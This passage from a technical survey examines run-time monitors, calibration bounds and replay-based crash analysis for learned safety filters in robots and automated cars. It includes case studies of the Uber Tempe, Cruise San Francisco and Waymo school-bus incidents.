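In testing, 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so an empty certificate did not mean the system was unsafe. The count of 29 depends on the designer's choice of λ = 4. With λ = 1, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the extra term had a usable bound. The estimates come from samples of the true state, so they are not proofs, and a robot with only camera images could not calculate them. The overlap can be calculated from recorded actions and their outcomes alone, but it gives no margin that a designer could build into the filter.

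## Tests of run-time monitors: can the system tell when its inference is unreliable?

A conditional certificate covers only the trusted inference region, so the robot has to detect during operation whether it is in that region and needs a safe fallback for when it isn't. The program that checks this is a *run-time monitor*. One example is Hu's inference score, a classifier that the car runs once at the start of each crossing. Other monitors run at every step and can also catch inference that goes wrong partway through.

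### The monitor's two errors

A *false alarm* occurs when the monitor rejects a situation in which inference would have worked, and a *missed alarm* occurs when it accepts one in which inference then fails. Most monitors output a number, such as a confidence between 0 and 1, and the designer picks the lowest value the robot will accept. Raising this cut-off reduces missed alarms but adds false ones.

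In an invented example, a car faces 10,000 starts, and inference will fail at 200 of them (the bad starts). If the monitor accepts a start, the car crashes from half of the bad starts and none of the good ones. If the monitor rejects a start, a fallback takes over, and the car crashes from 10% of the bad starts. From good starts, the car crashes 0.1% of the time with a gentle fallback and 2% of the time with a harsh one, which brakes so hard that other cars run into it.

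| Lowest confidence accepted | Good starts rejected | Bad starts accepted | Total crashes, gentle fallback | Total crashes, harsh fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 98 | 120 | 68 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 490 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 2,940 | 10 | 27 | 83 |

The strictest cut-off is the safest of the three with the gentle fallback but the least safe with the harsh one, because the harsh fallback causes 59 crashes from starts that were fine. Choosing a good cut-off therefore requires measuring the fallback.

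Most alarms are also false, because good starts are much more common than bad ones. At a cut-off of 0.6, the monitor rejects only 5% of the good starts, but these make up 490 of its 640 alarms. If the fallback is a human driver, about three out of four handovers are unnecessary, and the driver may stop taking them seriously.

### Confidence in each assumption of a proof

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, built monitors for systems that already have a safety proof. The proof holds only under certain assumptions, and the robot can't observe directly whether they are true. Their method has three steps:

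1. Prove the system safe under explicit assumptions.
2. For each assumption, build a monitor that estimates from the observations so far how likely it is to hold, and calibrate it on held-out data. If a monitor is well calibrated, the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where it reports 0.8.
3. Combine the estimates into one figure.

When the proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine the confidences in them is to multiply. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, which is right if the assumptions are independent.

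The proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. If the combined figure overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most 5 percentage points, it also overstates the probability of safety by at most 5 points. Limiting understatement is harder, because the system may stay safe even when an assumption is false.

These bounds concern calibration, which is an average over many moments, so they do not limit the share of runs, or of steps in a run, that contain a missed alarm. The bound for the product can also be very loose. With the calibration errors that Ruchkin and colleagues measured for the two monitors in their first test, the bound on the combined figure's average error is at least 0.53, while the measured error was 0.09.

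That test used a version of the mountain car, which had to reach the hilltop within 110 steps. The first assumption was that the proof covered the combination of starting position and sensor noise, and the second was that the car moved as the model predicted. In half of the cases, on average, the hill was steeper than the second assumption allowed. The other test used a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a one-in-three chance that a fin would get stuck.

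The table gives each monitor's *area under the curve*, the probability that it assigns a higher confidence to a randomly chosen good case than to a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. "Assumptions" means whatever the monitor was built to predict. For the product, that is both assumptions together.

| | Mountain car: assumptions | Mountain car: safety | Underwater vehicle: assumptions | Underwater vehicle: safety |
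|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 0.987 | 0.699 | 0.829 | 0.796 |
| Second monitor | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.676 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.887 | 0.784 | 0.820 | 0.821 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, though for the underwater vehicle the gain over the first monitor was small.

Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to reduce the monitors' overconfidence by penalising it more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the product's largest overstatement of safety fell from 0.18 to below zero. For the mountain car, it stayed at 0.18 because the second monitor became more overconfident in the cases where its confidence was already highest. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning rather than to make the final decision.

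### Disagreement between predictors

A robot that plans with a world model usually has no list of proved assumptions to check. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, instead monitor whether the robot is in a situation the model never learned. Their method, UNISafe, trains five or ten small networks on the same data to predict the next latent representation. Their predictions tend to match where training data were plentiful and to diverge elsewhere. Each network also predicts how random the outcome is, and the uncertainty measure subtracts this randomness so that familiar but unpredictable events do not count as unfamiliar.

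The designer sets the alarm threshold by conformal calibration in two stages. For each held-out run, they find the uncertainty level that is exceeded in only 5% of the run's steps. With 100 runs, the threshold is the 96th smallest of these levels. There is then at least a 95% chance that the uncertainty in a comparable new run will exceed the threshold in no more than 5% of steps.

This bound applies to each run, but it covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. There is no bound on missed alarms, because nobody has a representative sample of the situations missing from the training data.

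Seo and colleagues measured both errors on a simulated car whose training data never included the forbidden region. The car has only three state variables, so they could compute the exact safety value and compare it with the learned one.

| Threshold | Safe states rejected | Unsafe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 0.3 | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| As calibrated | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Raised by 0.3 | 1.3% | 56.1% |

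The calibrated threshold worked well here. But the calibration is based only on false alarms, so on another task the same procedure could set the threshold on the wrong side of that jump from 4.9% to 56.1%.

UNISafe also adds the unfamiliar states to the failure set before it trains the safety value. The filter therefore learns to steer away from them, as it would from an obstacle. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starts:

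| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known hazards | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar situations | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Both | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Both, without subtracting randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Avoiding both led to a third fewer failures than avoiding known hazards alone, but the filter intervened five times as often. Failures were slightly lower still in the last row, where the main drawback was that more than a quarter of the tasks were left unfinished.

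### Adjusting the margin after each step

A monitor can also judge a prediction one step later, by comparing it with what happened. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) do this with the learned safety value in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. Before an action, the filter predicts the safety value Q that will result. After the next observation, it computes an updated value R. It then adds the amount by which Q exceeded R, or zero if it did not, to a record of overestimates.

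The filter subtracts a margin q from each new prediction and hands control to the fallback if the result is too low. It sets q so that a share α_t of the recorded overestimates lies above it, and it adjusts that share after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin (a *miss*) and 0 otherwise. In the simulated car experiment, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each miss therefore lowers α_t by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the margin, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

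The technique, *adaptive conformal inference*, requires no assumption about how the data arise, so its guarantee still holds if the road or the people change. If α_t starts at α, the share of misses over T steps is at most

α + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT),

which is 0.2 + 17/T with these settings. Over 1,000 steps the limit is 21.7%, over 100 steps it is 37%, and over 20 steps there is no limit at all. The bound holds only as a long-run average over steps, and every miss could fall in the few seconds when the car is passing someone.

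The average also includes steps that the fallback controls. After enough misses, the margin becomes infinite and the fallback takes over. Steps under its control cannot count as misses, so even a worthless safety value would satisfy the guarantee. In one experiment with α = 0.2, the fallback was in control for 424 of every 1,000 steps. If all the misses fell in the other 576, about 35% of those steps could be misses.

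In that experiment, a car that saw only images drove among fixed and movable obstacles. Huriot and colleagues counted the steps with a negative learned safety value. There were 287 per 1,000 without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold, and between 20 and 54 with the adaptive margin, depending on α. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold, and 0.8 to 1.3 with the adaptive margin. Compared with the fixed threshold, the adaptive margin therefore reduced the number of goals reached by little, at most 0.4 per run.

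These counts are not collisions. The learned safety value both controlled the filter and scored it, so a state that the value wrongly judged safe would not appear in the results. The fallback may also be unsafe, since it comes from the same learned value. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" for such reasons.

### Comparing predictions with observations

If the learned value is wrong in the same way before and after a step, Q and R agree and the margin stays small. Cao and Bansal demonstrated this with a simulated car that entered a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car crashed both with Huriot and colleagues' filter and with UNISafe. The overestimate that Huriot and colleagues' method relies on stayed at zero for several steps, because the learned value indicated that the car was getting safer. The disagreement between UNISafe's networks hardly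 changed, because they were all wrong in much the same way.

Cao and Bansal monitor the world model itself by measuring, at each step, the distance between the latent representation it predicted and the one the encoder computes from the next image. This distance rose sharply in the slippery patch. Their filter searches a ball around the model's next prediction for the lowest safety value, and the fallback takes over if that value is too low. The ball's radius adapts to recent errors by the same rule. GUARDIAN also filters on the worst state in a set, but it calculates the set from an assumed disturbance instead of observed errors.

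An upper limit on the radius keeps the search away from representations that don't correspond to anything real. Cao and Bansal calibrate this limit on whole runs. With their simulation settings, there is at least a 95% chance that the error in a comparable new run of T steps exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of those steps. This probability applies to each run, but the bound is still on an average over the run's steps.

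| Steps in the run | Most misses, Huriot and colleagues | Most misses, Cao and Bansal (95% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No limit | No limit |
| 100 | 37% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 31.7% |

A miss in the first column is an overestimated safety value, and a miss in the second is a prediction error larger than the radius. Neither kind of miss is itself an accident. Cao and Bansal state that their method does not formally guarantee safety.

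Their experiments are more informative than the bound. In one, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded throws with each of four filters, for 480 runs in all. When the tomato was jerked out of the pan, UNISafe and the filter based on observed errors both prevented many failures, while Huriot and colleagues' method prevented few. When the images arrived ten steps late (about two thirds of a second), the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's.

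In simulation, the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal altered the timing of the predictions or delayed the images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. Their own filter completed the most tasks. It needs about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, but this still fits within the robot's 67-millisecond cycle.

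### Predicting inference failures or accidents

The designer also has to decide whether a monitor should predict inference failures or accidents. In Ruchkin and colleagues' mountain car example, the first monitor was almost perfect at predicting whether its own assumption held (0.987) but much worse at predicting safety (0.699), partly because the car could also fail if the hill was too steep. An engineer who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how well the monitor predicts safety.

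Violated assumptions coincided with accidents more often for the underwater vehicle than for the mountain car. When the assumptions were false, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, compared with 18% for the mountain car.

As with Hu's inference score, training the monitor on accidents instead would avoid rejections for harmless inference failures and could also catch failures of the filter. But this requires examples of accidents, and the monitor cannot detect kinds of accident that are missing from its training data. The block-stacking results are the closest to a direct comparison. The failure rate was 30% with the filter that avoided known hazards, 28% with the one that avoided unfamiliar situations, and 20% with both together. The comparison is rough because the second filter learned only from successful runs.

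For deciding when to reject, then, an accident predictor is the better basis if enough accident data exist, with an unfamiliarity check to cover what those data leave out. A separate inference monitor is still worth running for diagnosis, since an accident alarm does not indicate which component needs work:

| Inference monitor | Accident predictor | What to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | The estimator, and whether its training data cover this situation |
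| Alarm | No alarm | Whether the inference failure was harmless; if so, the robot may be rejecting too much |
| No alarm | Alarm | The safety value and the fallback, or a start from which no action was safe |
| No alarm | No alarm, but an accident happens | Both monitors, and the sensors they share |

These are only starting points, because either monitor can be wrong.

### Warnings that come in time

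A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the fallback to keep the system safe. The car from the earlier examples needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and it travels another metre for every 0.1 seconds before it brakes. The alarm must therefore come at least 11 metres before the line if an automatic fallback reacts in 0.1 seconds, and at least 30 metres before it if a human driver needs 2 seconds to take over.

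Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but uses up this distance. A monitor that makes ten observations a second and waits for five suspicious ones in a row can use up to 5 metres of it. A test on recorded data would show only the reduction in false alarms, unless it also checked when each alarm came.

Huriot and colleagues' update rule adds a further delay to the adaptive methods. Suppose the car drives for 100 steps without an overestimate. Each step adds 0.01, so α_t climbs from 0.2 to 1.2. If the car then reaches a slippery patch and every prediction is an overestimate, each one subtracts only 0.04, and the record still consists mostly of zeros. The margin rises above zero only after 25 overestimates in a row. At ten steps a second, the car travels 25 metres in that time. A designer could avoid this by capping α_t or discarding old steps, but the guarantee as stated assumes an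 uncapped α_t.

Cao and Bansal's filter is also reactive, because its radius grows only after a prediction goes wrong. It starts each run with the largest permitted radius, so it is most cautious when it has the least data. UNISafe can act earlier, because its safety value already treats an unfamiliar region ahead as one to avoid, provided its networks disagree about it.

In the vase task, a filter without adaptation intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Counting detected failures would score this as a success. Cao and Bansal's tomato experiment used a better measure, the number of failing runs that each filter rescued. This measure tests the monitor and the fallback together, including whether the alarm leaves the fallback enough time to work.

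The fallback can also be unreliable, so Seo and colleagues check the uncertainty of its action too. If that uncertainty also exceeds the threshold, the robot halts and asks for human help. They tested this on a real robot arm removing blocks from a Jenga tower. A block of a different colour did not stop the robot, but larger changes to the scene did. Halting works for this arm, but a moving car has no equivalent option, so its monitor has to raise the alarm while a tested manoeuvre is still available.

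### When the filter changes the behaviour it was calibrated on

A new filter makes the car drive differently, and pedestrians react to that, so the recorded errors may no longer represent the errors the car will encounter. This can happen even if the estimator, the camera and the road stay the same.

Suppose a car keeps a margin of 2 metres from pedestrians, and calibration shows that its forecasts of their positions are off by at most 1 metre in 90% of runs. The engineers therefore reduce the margin to 1 metre. People hesitate or hurry when a car passes that close, so the 90% error bound rises to 1.5 metres, and the calibration done with the old filter is wrong for the new one.

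The engineers can recalibrate and try again, setting each new margin equal to the last error bound. Suppose each metre taken off the margin adds half a metre to the bound. If a margin of 1.5 metres gives a bound of 1.25 metres, then a margin of 1.25 metres gives a bound of 1.375 metres, and the process settles at about 1.33 metres, where margin and bound agree. It settles because people's reactions change the bound by less than the margin changed. If each metre taken off the margin added 1.5 metres to the bound, the margins would swing further with every round.

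Alternatively, the engineers can allow for the reaction in advance. If they can show that the error bound changes by at most L metres for each metre of margin, a new margin m below the old 2 metres is large enough when

m ≥ 1 + L(2 − m).

With L = 0.5, this gives 1.33 metres in a single step. With a more cautious L = 0.8, it gives 1.44. L is hard to justify because it describes how people will react to a car they have not yet encountered. Changing the margin in small steps and collecting new data after each one reduces the risk of getting it wrong. Either way, the certificate should rest on fresh runs with the final filter. If those runs are done in a simulator, they are only as reliable as its model of people's reactions.

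This problem affects the four monitors to different degrees. Ruchkin and colleagues' calibration and UNISafe's threshold rely on held-out data that resemble later operation. Huriot and colleagues' average holds under any change in behaviour, but it is too weak to certify a single crossing. Cao and Bansal need comparable runs to limit the radius in their bound. They warn that the filter's recovery actions can break this condition if the calibration runs contain no such actions.

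A filter can also shift the data when no other person is involved. In Cao and Bansal's vase simulation, UNISafe's interventions repeatedly took the arm into states that its monitor classed as unfamiliar, which triggered more interventions until the arm stalled. This stalling did not occur in the tomato experiment, which replayed recorded actions. A monitor that has passed only replay tests may therefore stall the robot once its alarms control the motion.

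## Tracing single failures: replay tests and crash investigations

To find the cause of a particular failure, engineers have to change one component, run the same situation again and see whether the failure still happens. An alarm from an inference monitor shortly before a crash does not prove that a wrong estimate caused the crash. A count of runs that had both an inference failure and an accident, such as the 338 in Hu's experiment, does not prove it either.

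### The replay test

The engineers first rerun the failure with the true state in place of the estimate and leave the filter unchanged. They then restore the original estimator and replace the filter with an ideal controller. This controller must receive the same wrong estimate as the original filter and perform as well as its specification allows. If it received the true state, it would also correct the estimator's error.

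In the earlier braking example, a car at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose its filter should begin full braking at an estimated 11 metres from the line, which leaves room for an error of 1 metre. The estimated distance may be too long, a faulty filter may begin braking too late, or both may happen. The table gives the true distance from the line when full braking begins, and the car crashes if that distance is less than 10 metres.

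| Estimate too long by | Filter late by | As it happened | With the true state | With an ideal controller | With both | Cause of the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 9.0 m | 10.5 m | 9.5 m | 11 m | Inference |
| 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 9.0 m | 9.5 m | 10.5 m | 11 m | Controller |
| 0.7 m | 0.7 m | 9.6 m | 10.3 m | 10.3 m | 11 m | Both faults together |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 8.0 m | 9.5 m | 9.5 m | 11 m | Either fault alone |

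When both errors are 0.7 metres, neither is large enough to cause a crash by itself, so repairing either component prevents it. When both are 1.5 metres, the crash is prevented only if both components are repaired. Under a perception contract with a tolerance of 1 metre, this second crash would count as an inference failure, but fixing only the estimator would not prevent it.

The run with both replacements is needed because some crashes have another cause. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres to stop. It then crashes with the true state, with the ideal controller and with both, even though the fault may lie in neither component.

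The ideal controller is often the harder replacement to build. For Hu's scenario, it would need the exact safety value, which is impractical to compute with 18 state variables. Engineers could instead search for any sequence of actions that avoids the crash. If they find one, the crash was avoidable, but a controller with the wrong belief may have had no basis for choosing that sequence.

### Rerunning the same world

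Once the estimate changes, the car drives differently and the people around it react, so replaying a pedestrian's recorded path would give the wrong answer. In a simulator, engineers can instead keep the pedestrian's decision rule and random numbers the same and let the path change.

Recorded road data do not allow this. A world model can generate a video of what might follow a different action, but *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) argues that such a prediction differs from a true counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same world. In its example, a car emerged during the recorded episode and would still have emerged if the driver had acted differently. A model that only has to produce a plausible future could leave that car out, and the new action would appear to have avoided a danger that the model had merely omitted. The paper gets its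 reference videos from a simulator that can run the same world again with another action.

Investigators outside the company may not have the original software either. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) replays a real accident on a two-lane rural road from a 46-second video. After an oncoming pickup had passed, the automated car steered across the centre line, left the road and rolled over. The car's planner was not available, so the paper substitutes a simple one that follows the perceived centre of the lane. The substitute also left its lane, 0.4 seconds after the pickup had passed.

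This shows that errors in the perceived lane could have caused the accident, but the real planner may have failed for another reason. Repeating the replay does not help, because the substitute planner makes the same decisions every time.

### Searching where the classifier matters

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, used an early form of the replay test to look for failures before they happen on the road. *Falsification* means searching for a case in which a system breaks its safety requirement. Their system is an automatic brake that relies partly on a neural network to recognise obstacles in camera images. There are far too many possible images to test, so they narrow the search in five steps:

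1. Simulate the brake with a perfect classifier. Starts that still end in a collision are failures that better perception cannot prevent.
2. Simulate it again with a classifier that is always wrong. Starts that stay safe do not depend on the classifier.
3. Keep the starts that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the always-wrong one. These form the *region of uncertainty*.
4. Search for images that the real classifier gets wrong, but only in scenes that match this region.
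5. Run the complete system on those images to find out which mistakes cause a collision.

In their main case study, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 miles per hour from up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance exactly within 30 metres. Beyond that, the brake depends on the camera and an image network called AlexNet, so the classifier can matter only for starts at more than 30 metres. AlexNet tended to miss a vehicle in the middle of the road. These are six starts at which Dreossi and colleagues tested a missed vehicle, with a score that is negative if the cars collide:

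| Initial speed | Initial distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 |

At 25 miles per hour, the same mistake caused a collision from 40 metres but did no harm from 45. The researchers then moved the vehicle sideways in two of the pictures, to where AlexNet recognised it, and left the speed and distance unchanged. Neither collision happened again. This test is close to a replay with the true state, and it supports the conclusion that the missed detection caused the collisions.

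Another mistake had no effect on the outcome. A second network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a vehicle 4.88 metres away. At that distance the brake does not use the camera, and the car collides at almost any speed even with a perfect classifier. A tally of crashes would record an inference failure followed by an accident, although the failure did not cause the accident.

Using the region of uncertainty could also reduce the number of starting states that a conditional certificate rejects unnecessarily. Outside this region, the classifier's answer does not change the outcome, so there is no benefit in rejecting a starting state because inference might fail.

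This only works if the always-wrong classifier is the worst case. The answer to a yes-or-no question such as "is there a vehicle ahead?" can be wrong in only one way, but a position estimate or a belief can be wrong in countless ways, and an estimator that keeps changing its answer may do more harm than one that is consistently wrong. Dreossi and colleagues also do not claim to prove safety, since their search may miss failures.

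### Blaming modules in driving software

A self-driving car usually has several modules between its sensors and its brakes, so a failure can start in more places. *MoDitector* (2025) scores each module in simulation. It checks the planner's path for collisions with the objects that the earlier modules detected, not the objects actually present. If perception misses a pedestrian and the planned path runs through them, the method doesn't count this as a planning error. It scores the control module by comparing the car's actual movement with the planned movement.

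*MoDitector* counts only errors in a fixed window before the failure, on the grounds that earlier scenes affect the result less. That is often reasonable, but if an early estimation error has already left the car with no safe action, a short window misses that error and covers only the final manoeuvre.

The modules are harder to separate in *end-to-end* systems, which train perception, prediction and planning together. *Challenger* (2025) reports a manual review of failures of two such systems, UniAD and SparseDrive, in scenes with an aggressive driver. The reviewers found cases of *misforecasting*, in which the system wrongly predicted the other car's path, and *misplanning*, in which it chose an unsafe path despite fairly accurate forecasts. Misplanning corresponds to a controller failure. Misforecasting is weaker evidence that inference caused the failure, because nobody reran those cases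 with the correct forecast, and some of the plans might have been unsafe anyway.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes closer to a replay by editing a driving policy's internal predictions and checking whether its plan changes. In some cases the plan did not change. For example, one policy kept the same plan after the researchers made the vehicles ahead go faster, which should have let the car speed up. In another case, the predictions for other vehicles were completely wrong, and after the researchers corrected one, the planner turned in the wrong direction.

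These failures were selected, so they do not show how common the problem is. They do suggest that better predictions would not always make such a system safer. The edits may also be partly responsible, since they can put a network into an internal state it would never reach by itself.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decisions from its logs. The main entries in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) are:

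| Time before impact | What the system inferred | What the control logic did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 s | An unknown, stationary object | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 to 2.5 s | A bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Continued |
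| 1.5 s | An unknown, stationary object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as a new object, either stationary or travelling along a lane.

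Uber designed the software to wait one second when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because of concerns about false alarms. If the system could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

The log allows a rough replay on paper, though these calculations are not the NTSB's. With correct inference, the existing control logic would almost certainly have been good enough. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in that distance by decelerating at 2.7 metres per second squared. The software allowed up to 7, so the emergency rules would not have applied.

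With the original inference and a better controller, the result is less clear. The car recognised the emergency about 22 metres before the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 miles per hour. Police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 21 metres. But brakes take time to build up force, and Uber's software limited how quickly they could do so. Under that limit, the car would still have hit her at 30 miles per hour or more.

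Inference was therefore the main technical cause, and the control logic made the crash worse. Both also had interface problems. The path predictor treated a new label as a new object, so uncertainty about what she was also prevented it from predicting where she was going. The braking logic was slow because its designers did not trust the perception system's alarms.

Later evidence does not separate the causes any better. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber had changed both modules by then, although braking that early would not have needed the new emergency rules. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated its own emergency brake, which Uber's system had switched off. The brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the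 impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. However, Volvo not only replaced the controller in this simulation but also assumed ideal sensors.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than either module. She was the fallback for situations the software could not handle, but the software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It also cited Uber's inadequate safety culture.

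### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent as part of a law firm's report. Exponent concluded that it could not assign a single root cause, so it looked for the causes and contributing factors of each event. This approach is sensible because the impact and the dragging were different failures.

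In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) assembled a timeline from the report. The taxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. Its predictions 4.8 seconds before it hit her were consistent with the other car hitting her, but the software did not consider that possibility. After the other car hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently.

She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. The taxi first predicted a collision 0.37 seconds after she entered the lane, then took another 0.16 seconds to send braking and steering commands. About 70% of the delay came before the taxi predicted a collision, which suggests that inference was mainly at fault.

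According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. But Koopman's timeline, which cites the same analysis, suggests that this was true only until shortly after the first collision.

The dragging began with another wrong inference. Cruise's software estimates which side of the car was hit, what kind of object was involved and how severe the impact was, and these estimates determine what the car does next. The taxi had hit the pedestrian with its front bumper, but the system recorded a side impact. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started to pull over 0.05 seconds later. A mapping error also contributed. The taxi ended the pullover early only because its wheels slipped, and it never recognised that a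 person was underneath.

The control logic seems to have followed its design. In a recall notice published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise explains that its cars pull over after some collisions and stay where they are after others. Cruise attributes the error to the collision detection subsystem. If that subsystem had identified the impact correctly, the taxi might well have stayed still, though no published replay confirms this.

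A different controller could also have prevented the dragging without better inference. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have waited for its remote operators before moving, because it had recent data suggesting that it had hit a pedestrian. The operators connected within 5 seconds, but the taxi was already moving by then. If either repair alone would have worked, this failure resembles the braking example in which the crash required both faults. The software chose an irreversible action based on an uncertain estimate, when waiting a few seconds would have done little harm.

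Exponent also found no hardware or software failure. A reliability record that counts only broken components would therefore contain nothing about this accident.

### School buses, 2025

In a more recent case, an inference change exposed a weakness in the control logic. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 driverless vehicles that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing. It mentions 12 citations and no collisions.

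Waymo's software has features that move the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused the problem before August 2025, when Waymo released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. After the release, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

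Waymo changed the priorities so that staying stopped for the bus takes precedence over clearing the way. It did not describe this remedy as a correction to the predictions, so the repair was in control even though the trigger was in inference.

Comparing the three versions of the software serves as a rough replay test. The behaviour did not occur with the old predictions and old priorities, but it did with the new predictions and old priorities. It stopped with the new priorities, apparently with the new predictions still in place. This suggests that the failure required both the new predictions and the old priorities. However, the corrected version also included other improvements for school buses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new priorities.

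The new predictions may have been correct. A car waiting near a bus could really be in its way, and the right response would still be to wait. In that case, the controller was at fault, and the old predictions had hidden the problem.

### What crash records leave out

Engineers cannot work out each module's failure rate from crash and recall records alone, because they also need to count the errors that did no harm. Suppose one module makes 1,000 errors and another makes 20, and each module's errors lead to 10 crashes. The crash records make the two look equally unreliable, although the first fails 50 times as often and each error in the second is far more likely to cause a crash.

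Those errors rarely appear in public records. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, but the NTSB's report does not record how often the software had misclassified a pedestrian without consequences on those drives. The Waymo filing also does not give the number of school buses the cars stopped for correctly, so we cannot calculate a rate from its 12 citations.

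Publicity also affects which cases are investigated. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for opening the inquiry. A car that stops needlessly because of a wrong estimate is less likely to make the news, so public records probably understate the errors that make systems too cautious.

The technical detail needed to identify a cause may also be missing. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out that Exponent's analysis was heavily redacted. Exponent also lacked time to evaluate every relevant part of the software and relied on documents and data that Cruise supplied.

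Developers have data from the ordinary drives that public records leave out. They could measure how often each module errs by comparing its live output with a more careful later analysis of the same sensor data. They could then replay a random sample of those errors in simulation, including the harmless ones, to estimate how often each kind leads to an accident.
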